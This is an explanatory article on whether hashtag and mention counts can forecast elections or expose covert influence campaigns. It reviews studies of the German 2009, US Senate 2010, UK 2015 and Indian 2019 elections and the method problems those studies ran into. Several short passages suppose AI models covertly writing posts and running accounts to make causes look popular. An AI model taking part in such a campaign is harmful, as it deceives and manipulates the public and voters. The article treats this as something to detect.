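# Hashtag counts as an election signal and as a detector of AI-driven influence campaigns

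## What hashtag counts measure and the two uses made of them

A hashtag count is the number of social media posts that carry a particular hashtag over some period. Since 2010 researchers have used these counts, along with counts of posts that name a party or candidate, to forecast elections, mostly with data from Twitter (renamed X in 2023). Other researchers have searched the same data for covert campaigns, in which a hidden organiser makes a candidate or cause look more popular than it is. AI models can now write the posts in such a campaign and run the accounts that publish them, which raises the question of whether an unusual count could expose an AI-run campaign.

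### Hashtags, mentions, reposts and trends

A hashtag is a word or phrase with the # sign directly in front of it. Twitter users attached #jan25, for example, to posts about the Egyptian protests of 25 January 2011. Clicking a hashtag brings up other posts with the same tag. Anyone can attach one to a post, whatever they think of the subject. A post can have several hashtags and so add to several counts, though X's *How to use hashtags* recommends no more than two.

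X's *Glossary* defines a mention as a post that includes another account's username, which always starts with the @ sign. Election researchers use the word more loosely for any post that names a party or politician, and vote forecasts usually use this looser sense. A repost (formerly a retweet) shares someone's post with one's own followers under the original author's name, and a quote post adds a comment. Because a repost repeats the original text, including its hashtags, a single popular post can add thousands to a count unless the researcher removes reposts.

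The volume of a hashtag, name or phrase is the number of posts that contain it in a given period. High volume does not guarantee a place on the trending list, the platform's public list of topics whose volume is rising unusually fast. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, the platform's software splits posts into phrases, discards posts from accounts that fail a credibility check (new accounts with few followers, for instance), counts the remaining phrases over several lengths of time at once, and scores how strongly each is trending. It then picks, from millions of candidates a day, those that suit each user's location and interests, so two users may see different lists at the same moment. The list favours topics that are popular now over those that have been popular for a while, and X says the number of posts is only one factor in the ranking. A party named in 20,000 posts every day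 may therefore never trend, while a slogan that goes from no posts to a few thousand in an hour can.

### Why the research grew up on Twitter

Twitter was smaller than Facebook but far easier to study. Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, cited estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of Twitter users had made their profiles private, compared with more than half of Facebook users. Tweets were limited to 140 characters and had a few standard functions that a program could map fairly easily. Tufekci compared Twitter to the fruit fly, which biologists study heavily partly because it breeds quickly in the laboratory, and warned that a species chosen for convenience can mislead researchers about other species.

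Twitter also gave data away through its API, an interface that lets a program request data directly. Anyone could collect up to two million tweets a month from the previous seven days, and research institutions could search the whole archive, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). Many social scientists relied on a free stream of at most 1 per cent of all tweets, which *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) describes as a highly biased sample.

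Free access to Twitter's data ended in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *Post-Post-API Age* that the new prices were $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for one million. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to open public data to qualifying researchers, but most of the applicants in their survey, which covered several platforms, had been rejected or had received no reply. Research interest has also moved away from Twitter. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, searched the titles and abstracts of a leading social media conference and found Twitter in 45.7 per cent of those from 2012 to 2016, but in only 15.6 per cent of those from 2026. Most tests of post counts thus date from years when few campaigns could have used a language model to write their posts.

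### Volume share and its error

The simplest forecast takes a party's slice of the posts as its slice of the vote. If one candidate accounts for 55 per cent of mentions, the method predicts 55 per cent of the vote, as Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, a review of such forecasts. That slice is the volume share. With $c_i$ for the number of posts that mention party $i$, and $n$ parties in the count, it is

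$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

Researchers usually score the forecast by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual vote shares. If party $i$ wins a share $v_i$ of the vote,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - v_i|$$

Suppose three parties compete:

| Party | Volume share (%) | Vote share (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
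| A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The gaps add up to 20 points, and dividing by three gives an MAE of 6.7 points. The forecast is right about the winner, but it puts A 20 points ahead of B when the real lead was 5.

Adding three tiny parties with almost no mentions and almost no votes would spread the same 20 points of error over six parties, lowering the MAE to about 3.3 although the forecast for A, B and C is as bad as before. A small MAE also doesn't guarantee that a forecast picks the right winner. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) gives two examples from the 2010 US Senate races: a forecast for Kentucky picked the right winner with an MAE of 39.6 points, while one for California picked the wrong winner with an MAE of 6.3. Gayo-Avello proposes that a method should have to beat a forecast that repeats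 the previous election's result.

### From a voter to a count

The link between posts and votes depends on five conditions, each of which can fail: voters use the platform, those users post about politics, their posts express support, each person counts equally in the total, and the accounts belong to real people.

Hashtag counts can only reflect voters who use the platform. About 11 per cent of Americans used Twitter in 2009, and they were overwhelmingly young. By 2014 the share was still under 20 per cent. People who cannot vote in an election also post about it. Gayo-Avello found only two studies that had restricted their data to users in the place where the election was held. Studies of German and Dutch elections could use language as a rough filter, but this helps little when people discuss an election in English.

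Political hashtag counts cover only people who choose to post about politics, and they are not a random sample of citizens. Gayo-Avello doubted that anyone could correct for this from Twitter data alone. The counts also miss the many people who discuss a subject without tagging it. Tufekci followed the 2013 protests over Istanbul's Gezi Park, when activity on twenty protest hashtags rose sharply on 30 May and had dropped away by 3 June, although neither the protests nor the discussion had died down. Protesters told her that once everyone knew the topic, a tag only wasted characters, so they kept tags for drawing attention to something new. A falling hashtag count can therefore mean that a subject has taken over the conversation.

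A hashtag count does not separate support from opposition. Almost everyone who used #jan25 in the samples Tufekci drew backed the Egyptian revolution, but of every hundred tweets with #Bahrain, about 80 supported that country's uprising, 15 strongly opposed it and 5 were neutral. Repost counts have the same problem. During the Gezi protests, opponents of Ankara's mayor reposted his messages to ridicule them, which raised his total. In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues tested several Twitter measures against election results and polls and concluded that they indicate attention to politics rather than political support.

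An election gives everyone one vote, and polls also count people equally. *Research Synthesis* (2021), an essay in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, describes current scholarship as treating public opinion as the sum of equally weighted individual attitudes. Post counts instead give the most weight to whoever posts most. In the data for *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, a forecast of the 2009 German election by Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 3.9 per cent of users wrote 44.3 per cent of the political tweets. On average, each of these users counted about twenty times as much as each of the others.

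Using hashtag counts as an election signal assumes that the accounts belong to real people. Spammers and propagandists can create fake accounts in bulk and post from them around the clock. Gayo-Avello found that none of the studies he reviewed had tried to remove such posts, although some acknowledged the problem.

A volume share can still be accurate when these conditions hold only in part, provided that they fail to the same degree for every party. A little algebra makes the point. Of $N$ voters, a share $v_i$ choose party $i$. Let $u_i$ be the fraction of those who use the platform, $p_i$ the fraction of these users who post about the party, and $r_i$ the average number of posts each of them writes. Add $h_i$ posts from people who will not vote for the party, such as critics, journalists and foreigners, and $f_i$ posts from fake accounts. Then

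$$c_i = N \, v_i \, u_i \, p_i \, r_i + h_i + f_i$$

The volume share equals the vote share if the product $u_i p_i r_i$ is the same for every party and the extra posts, $h_i + f_i$, are zero or proportional to the votes. Differences in Twitter use between the supporters of rival parties cause error, but low use alone does not. For example, if two parties each win half the vote, there are no critics or fakes, and one party's supporters post twice as often as the other's, that party takes 67 per cent of the volume and the MAE is 16.7 points.

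The researcher sees only the total, $c_i$, and errors in its parts can cancel out by chance. For example, hostile posts about a party can make up for supporters who don't post. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the method will work next time.

### Estimating support and detecting manipulation

A forecaster wants to recover $v_i$ from the count and treats everything else in the equation as a nuisance. Someone looking for covert campaigns wants to know whether $f_i$ is large, or whether an organiser has directed the real accounts, and does not need the vote share. The second use is nearly as old as the first. Gayo-Avello's review describes Truthy, a system that Ratkiewicz and colleagues presented in 2011 to detect "astroturf" campaigns, which simulate grassroots support.

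The two uses need different evidence. To justify forecasting, researchers would need predictions made before the vote, over many elections, with errors small enough to compete with those of polls and of using the previous result as the forecast. To test detection, they need hashtags that investigators know were manipulated and others they know were not, so they can measure how often an alarm based on the count is right and how often genuine enthusiasm sets it off.

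How well hashtag counts predict elections does not show how well they detect influence campaigns, or vice versa. Party A in the example above had half the mentions and 40 per cent of the votes. Fake accounts could have produced the surplus, but so could a younger following or a scandal that set its opponents talking, so a gap between posts and votes does not prove manipulation. A small gap does not rule it out either, since a fake campaign for a party whose real supporters seldom post could bring its share of mentions closer to its share of votes. Labels can also blur the distinction between the two uses. A study of the 2019 Indian election turned hashtag counts into a "popularity score" and an "influence score", neither of which shows whether a post changed anyone's mind.

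A bot is an account run wholly or mostly by software. Many bots are openly automated and harmless, such as those that post weather warnings. In coordinated amplification, many accounts post to a shared plan to make something look popular, which doesn't require bots. Tufekci describes how Ankara's mayor asked his followers to be at their devices at a set time, then announced the hashtag #cnnislying. More than 4,000 accounts forwarded the announcement, and the tag trended worldwide. His appeal was public, but an organiser can give the same instructions in secret.

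Organic activity comes from users' separate decisions, without a hidden organiser. It can be just as sudden as coordinated activity, because a televised debate or an earthquake reaches millions of people at once, and thousands of them may use the same hashtag within minutes.

An AI-driven influence campaign is a covert effort to shape opinion in which AI models write the content, run the accounts, or both. A candidate who publishes speeches drafted with a chatbot is not running one if the publishing is done openly. The campaign can be any size, from thousands of posts that flood a hashtag to a few dozen replies placed where its operators expect the right readers to see them. The few dozen replies would barely change the hashtag's count.

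## Attempts to predict elections from post counts

Researchers began forecasting with tweets in earnest after Germany's federal election of 27 September 2009. Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September that named one of the six parties in the German parliament or a prominent politician from one of them. The parties ranked in the same order by tweets as by votes, and their shares of tweets differed from their shares of the vote by 1.65 percentage points on average. The last polls from six research institutes were slightly more accurate. The team concluded that the predictive power of a simple count "even comes close to traditional election polls".

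The finding surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found online political talk to be a poor guide to party support. On a Canadian message board, the party that won an absolute majority had received only 27.2 per cent of party mentions, and German campaign blogs in 2005 had given small parties far more space than their support warranted. A few heavy users dominated the Twitter debate too, but the tweet totals still matched the election result.

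In a longer version of the work, *Election Forecasts With Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011) accepted that Twitter users do not represent the electorate, but argued that accurate forecasts don't require a representative sample. Traders in a financial market are not representative either, yet prices combine what they know. The paper suggested that follower numbers and reposts could partly serve the same function on Twitter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that bloggers, unlike traders, have no financial reason to be accurate. Tumasjan and colleagues replied that prediction markets, where people bet on events, forecast equally well with play money and real money.

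This reply does not address a weakness in the analogy. People who buy shares in a candidate on a prediction market are betting, for money or points, on who will win, but people who tweet a party's name may be cheering, complaining or passing on news, so counting their tweets does not combine anyone's forecasts. The theory that Tumasjan's team relied on also requires people to judge independently, whereas reposts copy other people's messages.

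### The Pirate Party

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, reproduced the original result with their own collection of tweets from the same campaign. For the same dates they found far more party mentions than Tumasjan's team, 178,825 against 102,666, but the volume shares were similar and the error was slightly smaller, at 1.51 points. They then varied two choices that Tumasjan's team had not explained.

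One was the period. The original count stopped on a Saturday eight days before the election, a date with no obvious significance in the campaign. Other periods gave larger errors:

| Tweets counted from | To | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | 19 September (original dates) | 1.51 |
| 20 August | 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August | 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 September | 19 September | 1.90 |
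| 10 September | 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 September | 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August | 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |

Polls usually become more accurate as an election approaches. The error in the tweet-based predictions grew as the researchers dropped older tweets, and it also grew when they added the last eight days of the campaign. Short periods contain fewer tweets, so a single day's news can affect the result more. This may explain part of the pattern, but not why the full campaign produced a larger error than the original dates.

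The other choice was the list of parties. Tumasjan's team counted only parties that already sat in parliament, which left out the Pirate Party, a new party with strong support on Twitter, in blogs and in online forums. When Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen added it, the forecast collapsed. The vote shares below are shares of the votes for these seven parties:

| Party | Share of votes (%) | Share of mentions (%) |
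|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| Die Linke (The Left) | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Grüne (Greens) | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Piraten (Pirates) | 2.1 | 34.8 |

The MAE rose to more than 9 points, and by this method the Pirates would have led the next government. Pirate voters were far more likely than other voters to be on Twitter and to post about their party, so there were many more tweets per Pirate vote (see the equation in the previous section).

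Jungherr and colleagues considered the argument that leaving out the Pirates was reasonable because everyone knew the party would not enter parliament, but they asked how everyone knew. That knowledge probably came at least partly from opinion polls, in which case the Twitter forecast relied on the polls it was supposed to rival. According to Gayo-Avello's survey of the field, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), Tumasjan's team published a response in which they presented Twitter as a complement to polls and said the forecast had not been their main finding. Gayo-Avello was not persuaded, and pointed out that the original title began with "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

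Jungherr (2013), in *Tweets and votes, a special relationship*, tested four measures on the 2009 election: hashtags that named a party, explicitly positive or negative mentions of a party, hashtags that named either of the two candidates for chancellor, and the number of users who posted such hashtags. He found "little, if any, systematic relationship" with the vote. This is the most direct test of hashtags from that election, and its count of users also addresses the problem of heavy posters. One reason for the result may be that all four measure attention. *How to predict an election* (World Economic Forum, 2016) gives the example of a gaffe video, which can multiply a candidate's mentions without winning any votes.

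### Six Senate races in the United States

One German election could not show whether the method worked elsewhere. *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, 2011) applied it to six closely fought US Senate races of 2010. For the January special election in Massachusetts, it used an almost complete set of the tweets that named the candidates, 234,697 in total. For the five November races, it used 13,019 tweets from the final week, drawn from a random sample of all Twitter traffic.

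They made two forecasts for each race. The first was the volume share, calculated from tweets that named only one of the two candidates. For the second they scored the sentiment of each tweet with a list of positive and negative words, adding one for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word. A total above zero made the tweet positive, a total below zero made it negative, and they ignored the rest. If $P_A$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of positive and negative tweets about candidate A, and $P_B$ and $N_B$ the same for candidate B, the forecast for A is

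$$\text{share}_A = \frac{P_A + N_B}{P_A + N_A + P_B + N_B}$$

A hostile tweet about B thus counts in A's favour, which should correct the main defect of raw counts. Gayo-Avello lists the results in his meta-analysis:

| State | MAE of tweet count | Count picked the winner? | MAE of sentiment score | Sentiment picked the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6.3 | No | 1.2 | Yes |
| Colorado | 24.6 | No | 12.4 | Yes |
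| Nevada | 2.1 | Yes | 4.7 | No |
| California | 3.8 | Yes | 6.3 | No |
| Kentucky | 39.6 | Yes | 1.2 | Yes |
| Delaware | 26.5 | No | 19.8 | No |

The counts correctly predicted three of the six winners, the number expected on average from random guessing. Their average error was 17.1 points. In Kentucky, the winner got about nine-tenths of the tweets in a race that was fairly close. In Colorado, the winner got 50.9 per cent of the two-party vote but only 26.3 per cent of the tweets.

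Sentiment scoring cut the average error to 7.6 points and also predicted three winners correctly. The two methods predicted different winners in Massachusetts, Colorado, Nevada and California, with counts right in two of these races and sentiment right in the other two. A forecaster with both predictions before election day would have had no basis for choosing between them.

The sentiment method's lower error is also hard to attribute to accurate measurement of opinion. Metaxas and his co-authors hand-labelled tweets from 2,259 Massachusetts users and compared their labels with the software's. The software was right 36.85 per cent of the time, slightly better than choosing at random among positive, negative and neutral. They also ran it on 925 tweets from an organised smear campaign against the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley, and it classed 369 as positive and 212 as neutral.

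### Predictions written after the vote

Gayo-Avello began his list of flaws with "It's not prediction at all!" He had found no paper that forecast an election before it took place. Every author had collected tweets, waited for the result and then shown that a forecast could have been made. Such a study can describe a pattern, but its author already knows the result when deciding how to analyse the data.

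The Massachusetts data show how much this matters. Scott Brown, the Republican, won with 52.4 per cent of the two-party vote. Over the whole period from 13 to 20 January he had 53.25 per cent of the tweets, an error of less than one point. But the last of those tweets came after the polls had closed, when people were discussing his victory. Metaxas and colleagues divided the total by date:

| Period | Coakley (%) | Brown (%) |
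|---|---|---|
| Six days before the election | 53.9 | 46.1 |
| Election day (20 hours) | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| After the election (10 hours) | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| All tweets | 46.75 | 53.25 |

Tweets posted before the vote pointed to Coakley, but Brown won, and a third of all his mentions came in the ten hours after his victory. A researcher who had not checked the dates could have counted those mentions and reported a successful prediction.

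Less obvious choices can have the same effect. A researcher must decide which names to search for, which dates and parties to include, whether to count tweets or users, whether to score sentiment, and whether to compare the forecast with votes, seats or polls. In the German case, the seven periods and two party lists that Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen tried already allow 14 forecasts. Counting users as well as tweets makes 28, and adding a sentiment version of each makes 56. Some of these will probably be close to the result, whatever it is. A researcher who knows the result can mislead without cheating, by finding good reasons to choose the version that fits it.

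A forecast can succeed or fail depending on how it is scored. Gayo-Avello's own forecast for the 2008 US presidential election, which he also calculated afterwards, correctly had Barack Obama winning nationally. It failed when scored state by state, because it had Obama winning Texas, where he lost.

Published results probably also make the method look more reliable than it is, because researchers tend to submit successes and leave failures unpublished. Gayo-Avello calls this the file-drawer effect, a term from earlier work. Readers then assume that success is the norm, and a team whose forecast fails has to explain what it did wrong. Nobody knows how many failures went unpublished, so the size of the bias can't be measured.

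### What a forecast has to beat

Picking half the winners is a poor record in the United States, where a forecaster with no data could do much better by always choosing the incumbent, the politician who already holds the seat. According to Metaxas and colleagues, incumbents won 91.6 per cent of congressional races in 2008 and 84.5 per cent in 2010, a year of strong public discontent. They argue that any method for picking winners should therefore beat this rule. They describe a study of Google searches that did badly by this standard. In its best group of races, search volume picked 81 per cent of the winners in 2008 and only 34 per cent in 2010.

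For vote shares, Gayo-Avello calculated how far off his own baseline, the previous result, would have been in each election that researchers had tried to forecast from Twitter. The table gives the MAE in points:

| Election | Previous result repeated | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 (six parties) | 3.75 | 1.65 | none |
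| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | none |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| French president, 2012 (second round) | 4.70 | none | 3.26 |
| French parliament, 2012 (first round) | 4.68 | none | 2.38 |

Tweet counts predicted the vote more accurately than the previous election's result did in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, and less accurately in the other three elections. Their error was smaller by 2.1, 0.7 and 1.5 points in those three countries, but larger by more than 8 points in two of the others. In Germany, tweet counts were more accurate in all seven periods in the reanalysis, with an error of at most 3.34 points against 3.75 for the previous result, but only when the Pirate Party was left out.

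Sentiment forecasts did better, beating the old result in five of six elections. Two of those five used opinion polls. The Irish researchers trained their software on polls of the election they were forecasting. The Dutch team used polls to correct for the political leanings of Twitter users, but this correction made the forecast worse than the plain count. The two French forecasts are the most encouraging. They used software that learned from examples labelled by people instead of a fixed word list. They still did worse than the polls, overstating the far left and understating the far right.

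Gayo-Avello also tested whether counts could identify individual voters. On election day in 2008, a website called TwitVote asked people to announce their vote in a tweet with the hashtag #twitvote. He guessed each person's vote from the candidate they had mentioned most and compared the guess with the announcement. He also made random guesses based only on the overall split, 85.9 per cent for Obama. The tweet counts did worse than random guessing for Obama's voters and much worse for John McCain's. The word-list method did slightly better than random guessing. When it labelled someone a McCain voter, it was right 17.7 per cent of the time, against about 14 per cent for random guesses.

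Each #twitvote post declared a vote, so its meaning was clear, but the posts still did not represent the electorate because they came only from people who chose to take part. Obama received about 86 per cent of these declared votes but won 53 per cent of the national vote.

### The best case for counting

In the largest study in favour of the method, *More Tweets, More Votes*, DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues (2013) examined 795 contested races for the US House of Representatives. They found 542,969 tweets that named a candidate in a random sample of more than 3.5 billion tweets from the 2010 and 2012 campaigns. For each district, they compared the Republican's share of these tweets with the Republican's share of the vote. Each extra point of tweet share went with an extra 0.268 points of vote share in 2010 and 0.288 points in 2012. Counting users instead of tweets gave almost the same result.

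The number of races makes chance an unlikely explanation, but incumbents also get talked about more, and so do candidates in districts that favour their party. For 2010 the team therefore controlled for incumbency, the district's 2008 presidential vote, its demographic make-up, and the share of CNN transcripts that mentioned each candidate. With these controls, the effect of tweet share fell from 0.268 to 0.022. A difference of one standard deviation in tweet share, about 32 points, went with only 0.7 points of the vote, compared with about 11 points for being a Republican incumbent.

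The remaining effect is statistically significant, and DiGrazia and colleagues suggest that what voters say may be useful in House districts, which pollsters rarely survey. They propose that strong candidates attract comment from both friends and enemies, which would explain why the link appears even when praise and criticism are not separated. If so, tweets mostly reflect a strength that a forecaster could learn about from other sources. DiGrazia and colleagues had no comparable control data for 2012 and did not report how well a model fitted to one election predicted the other.

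One of the team, Fabio Rojas, made a much stronger claim in the *Washington Post*, writing that their Twitter data had "predicted the winner in 404 out of 406 competitive races" in 2010. A Roll Call columnist dismissed the claim in *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (2013), and the political scientist Jonathan Nagler disputed the figure in a guest post, *No, you can't predict US congressional election outcomes with tweet shares* (2013). The published regression supports their doubts. On its own, tweet share accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the 2010 vote, and the simple equation forecasts a Republican win wherever the Republican has more than about 48 per cent of the tweets. A relationship that weak would miscall far more than two races. The full model accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, but most of that came from incumbency and party loyalty rather than tweets.

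A study with a different design supports the same conclusion. According to Gayo-Avello, its model of the 2010 US elections correctly predicted 81.5 per cent of winners from facts such as party and incumbency, and 83.8 per cent after adding data from the candidates' own tweets.

The best support for counting people rather than posts comes from Chile's October 2020 referendum on whether to draft a new constitution. Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates (2022), in *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!*, collected 2.3 million tweets from 251,000 accounts over the three months before the vote. Some users had put #apruebo ("I approve") or #rechazo ("I reject") in their profile names. The researchers used these accounts to train software that sorted the others by their words, hashtags and contacts. It classified 81.20 per cent of accounts as approving and 17.34 per cent as rejecting, and left 1.46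 per cent unsorted. In the vote, 78.31 per cent approved.

This design deals with two of the failures described earlier by counting heavy posters once and using software to try to work out which side each person is on. The match is good but slightly weaker than it looks, because leaving out the unsorted accounts puts approval at 82.4 per cent, an error of about 4 points. It also comes from a single vote with a lopsided result, and the researchers reported it afterwards. In a referendum as close as 52 to 48, a 4-point error could mean predicting the wrong winner.

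In *Can Social Media Engagement Predict Election Results?*, Wang, Sundar and Ram (2024) analysed 830,796 tweets with hashtags about nine US Senate races in 2014, 2016 and 2018, from 1 September to election day. They measured how volume and sentiment grew, on the theory that a winning candidate's support grows faster as more people join in, and built a model to find the date when the rivals' curves diverge. They conclude that this growth can predict the outcome and that bots played a negligible part. Growth is a more plausible signal than a raw total because it removes some of the constant difference between famous and obscure candidates. But the study covers only nine races, all decided before it was published. The model would have to be tested on its predictions for new races, made before the results were known, before anyone could compare it with polls or incumbency.

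### A forecast published in advance

In *140 Characters to Victory?*, Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015) took up Gayo-Avello's challenge and forecast the British general election of 7 May 2015 before it took place. Between 28 November 2014 and 9 March 2015 they collected 13.9 million tweets that named a party or its leader. They dropped clearly negative tweets, added up the sentiment scores of the others, and used each party's share of the total as its predicted share of the vote.

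They also corrected for ambiguous words. Three people checked a sample of tweets and found that 78.9 per cent of those containing "Labour" were about the Labour Party, but only 19.4 per cent of those containing "Greens" were about the British Green Party. Most of the other "Greens" tweets were about the Australian Greens.

To turn votes into seats, they calculated how far each party had moved since 2010 and applied the same change in every constituency. In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, for instance, the Conservatives had won in 2010 by 41.2 per cent to Labour's 36.6. The forecast took 6.8 points from the Conservatives and 0.7 from Labour, and so gave the seat to Labour by 35.9 to 34.4. Their preprint carries the date 6 May, the day before the vote. The result was very different:

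| Party | Vote in 2010 (%) | Forecast vote (%) | Actual vote (%) | Forecast seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36.1 | 29.3 | 36.8 | 285 | 330 |
| Labour | 29.0 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 306 | 232 |
| UKIP | 3.1 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 23.0 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 21 | 8 |
| Scottish National Party | 1.7 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 9 | 56 |
| Green | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast predicted that Labour would be the largest party in a parliament without a majority, but the Conservatives won a majority. Opinion polls had missed that too. A more damaging error was predicting nearly double the actual vote for UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union. Tweet counts had similarly overestimated the Pirates' vote in Germany. Over the six parties, the forecast's MAE was just over 5 points, hardly better than the 5.4 points from repeating the 2010 result, although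 2010 was a poor guide to an election in which the Liberal Democrat vote collapsed.

The Scottish error had another cause, which was that Burnap and colleagues could not tell where most tweets came from. The Scottish National Party (SNP) stands only in Scotland, but only about 1 per cent of tweets carried a precise location, so they spread the party's gains evenly over the whole country, not just Scotland. This gave the SNP 9 seats, when it won 56. They had warned in the paper that their figure for the party was too low. A better count of tweets would not have solved the problem, because the forecast already gave the SNP almost twice its true share of the vote.

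### Forecasts since 2024

Researchers have kept trying to predict votes from posts despite these results. *Can LLMs Help Predict Elections?* (2024) studies whether language models can improve forecasts of Indian elections from posts on X. Its survey of earlier work calls social media data "a powerful tool" for predicting results and repeats the finding about the 2009 German election that Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen had rebutted twelve years earlier.

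Other forecasters now use language models to simulate voters instead of counting real voters' posts. *GA-S$^3$* (2025), which presents one such simulation, lists several attempts to predict the 2024 US presidential election. ElectionSim is a framework for simulating the whole election, and another attempt has a language model reason step by step through a combination of real and synthetic data. One forecast on the list predicted 268 electoral votes for Donald Trump and 259 for Kamala Harris. Trump won by 312 to 226, so the forecast had the right leader but a much closer race.

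Simulation avoids some faults of tweet counts, such as the weight they give to heavy posters, but it still allows prediction after the fact and may make that problem worse. A researcher who runs a simulation after the election can still adjust it until it fits, and the language model's training data may also include the result. The remedy is still to publish a forecast before the vote and compare it with a simple baseline, as Gayo-Avello recommended in 2012.

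Repeating the older studies has also become expensive. Burnap's team collected about four million tweets a month, four times the limit of X's $5,000 plan.

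## The 2019 Indian election, where hashtags were both counted and manipulated

India elected the lower house of its parliament in seven rounds of voting between 11 April and 19 May 2019, and officials began counting the votes on 23 May. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won by a landslide. Its main rival was the Indian National Congress, whose leading candidate was Rahul Gandhi. Twitter reported 396 million "conversations" from 1 January to 23 May, a 600 per cent increase over the 2014 election period, according to *Researchers detail manipulation of Twitter in 2019 Indian election* (Hendrix, 2021).

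Two research teams studied hashtags in the 2019 Indian election. One counted hashtags and compared the totals with the results in three seats. The other joined WhatsApp groups of BJP supporters and watched organisers plan hashtags that trended across India a few hours later. Together, the studies make it possible to work out what happens to a hashtag forecast when a party manufactures some of the hashtags.

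### Scoring candidates by their hashtags

In *Hashtags are (not) judgemental*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out how much of an election they could reconstruct from hashtags alone. From 5 February to 25 June 2019, they checked the trends in 22 Indian cities every hour, and every 15 minutes on voting days. They picked out the election hashtags by hand and collected 45.1 million tweets containing them, then dropped the roughly four-fifths that were retweets or quotes. After more cleaning, they had 8.2 million tweets containing 24.9 million hashtags, about three per tweet.

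They then needed to know which hashtags belonged with which candidate. They treated each tweet's hashtags as the words of a sentence and trained a skip-gram model on these sentences. Such a model represents every hashtag as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, and adjusts the numbers so that hashtags used in similar company end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

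$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The value is near 1 when people use the two hashtags in similar contexts and near 0 when they do not.

Hashtags that appear alongside similar hashtags can still express different opinions. The ten hashtags closest to #modi included #modiji, a respectful form of the name, but also #modiobsession. The ten closest to #congress included #congressparty, #congressendgame and #hitler. The hashtag closest to #raga, short for Rahul Gandhi, was #pappu, a nickname that mocks him. The model was also trained on a small and unusual part of the data, the 212,935 tweets (2.6 per cent of the total) with five or more hashtags.

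To find contests to study, Gupta and colleagues searched for hashtags containing "vs" or "versus", such as #smritiiranivsrahulgandhi. The search turned up eight candidates, and the team kept the three most prominent contests. For each they took the ten hashtags most similar to the "vs" hashtag, sorted them by candidate and removed any that belonged to both, such as #amethi, the name of the seat. If a candidate has $n$ remaining hashtags and people used hashtag $i$ a total of $C_i$ times, then

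$$\text{popularity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

This popularity score adds up praise and abuse alike. The team therefore labelled each hashtag by hand as positive, negative or neutral and calculated a second score from the $x$ positive and $y$ negative ones:

$$\text{influence} = \sum_{i=1}^{x} C_i^{+} - \sum_{i=1}^{y} C_i^{-}$$

Neutral hashtags do not affect the influence score, which does not measure persuasion despite its name. Both scores count hashtag uses, so one tweet with three friendly hashtags can add three points, and a person who posts it daily for a week can add 21.

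The two scores gave these results:

| Seat | Winner | Opponent in the study | Higher popularity score | Higher influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amethi | Smriti Irani (BJP) | Rahul Gandhi (Congress) | Gandhi | Irani |
| East Delhi | Gautam Gambhir (BJP) | Atishi Marlena (Aam Aadmi Party) | Nearly level | Gambhir |
| Bhopal | Pragya Singh Thakur (BJP) | Digvijaya Singh (Congress) | Thakur | Thakur |

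The popularity score predicted the winner in one of the three pairs, got another wrong and could not separate the third. The influence score was higher for the winner in all three, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that it can predict election outcomes from hashtags alone.

### Testing the three correct results

Getting three contests right is weak evidence for a forecasting method, because coin tosses would do it one time in eight. The way the team arrived at the influence score weakens the evidence further. They collected data for a month after the votes were counted, so they knew who had won. They first compared the popularity score with the results, saw no clear pattern, and then added sentiment in the hope of improving the match. They tested the resulting influence score only on the same three contests.

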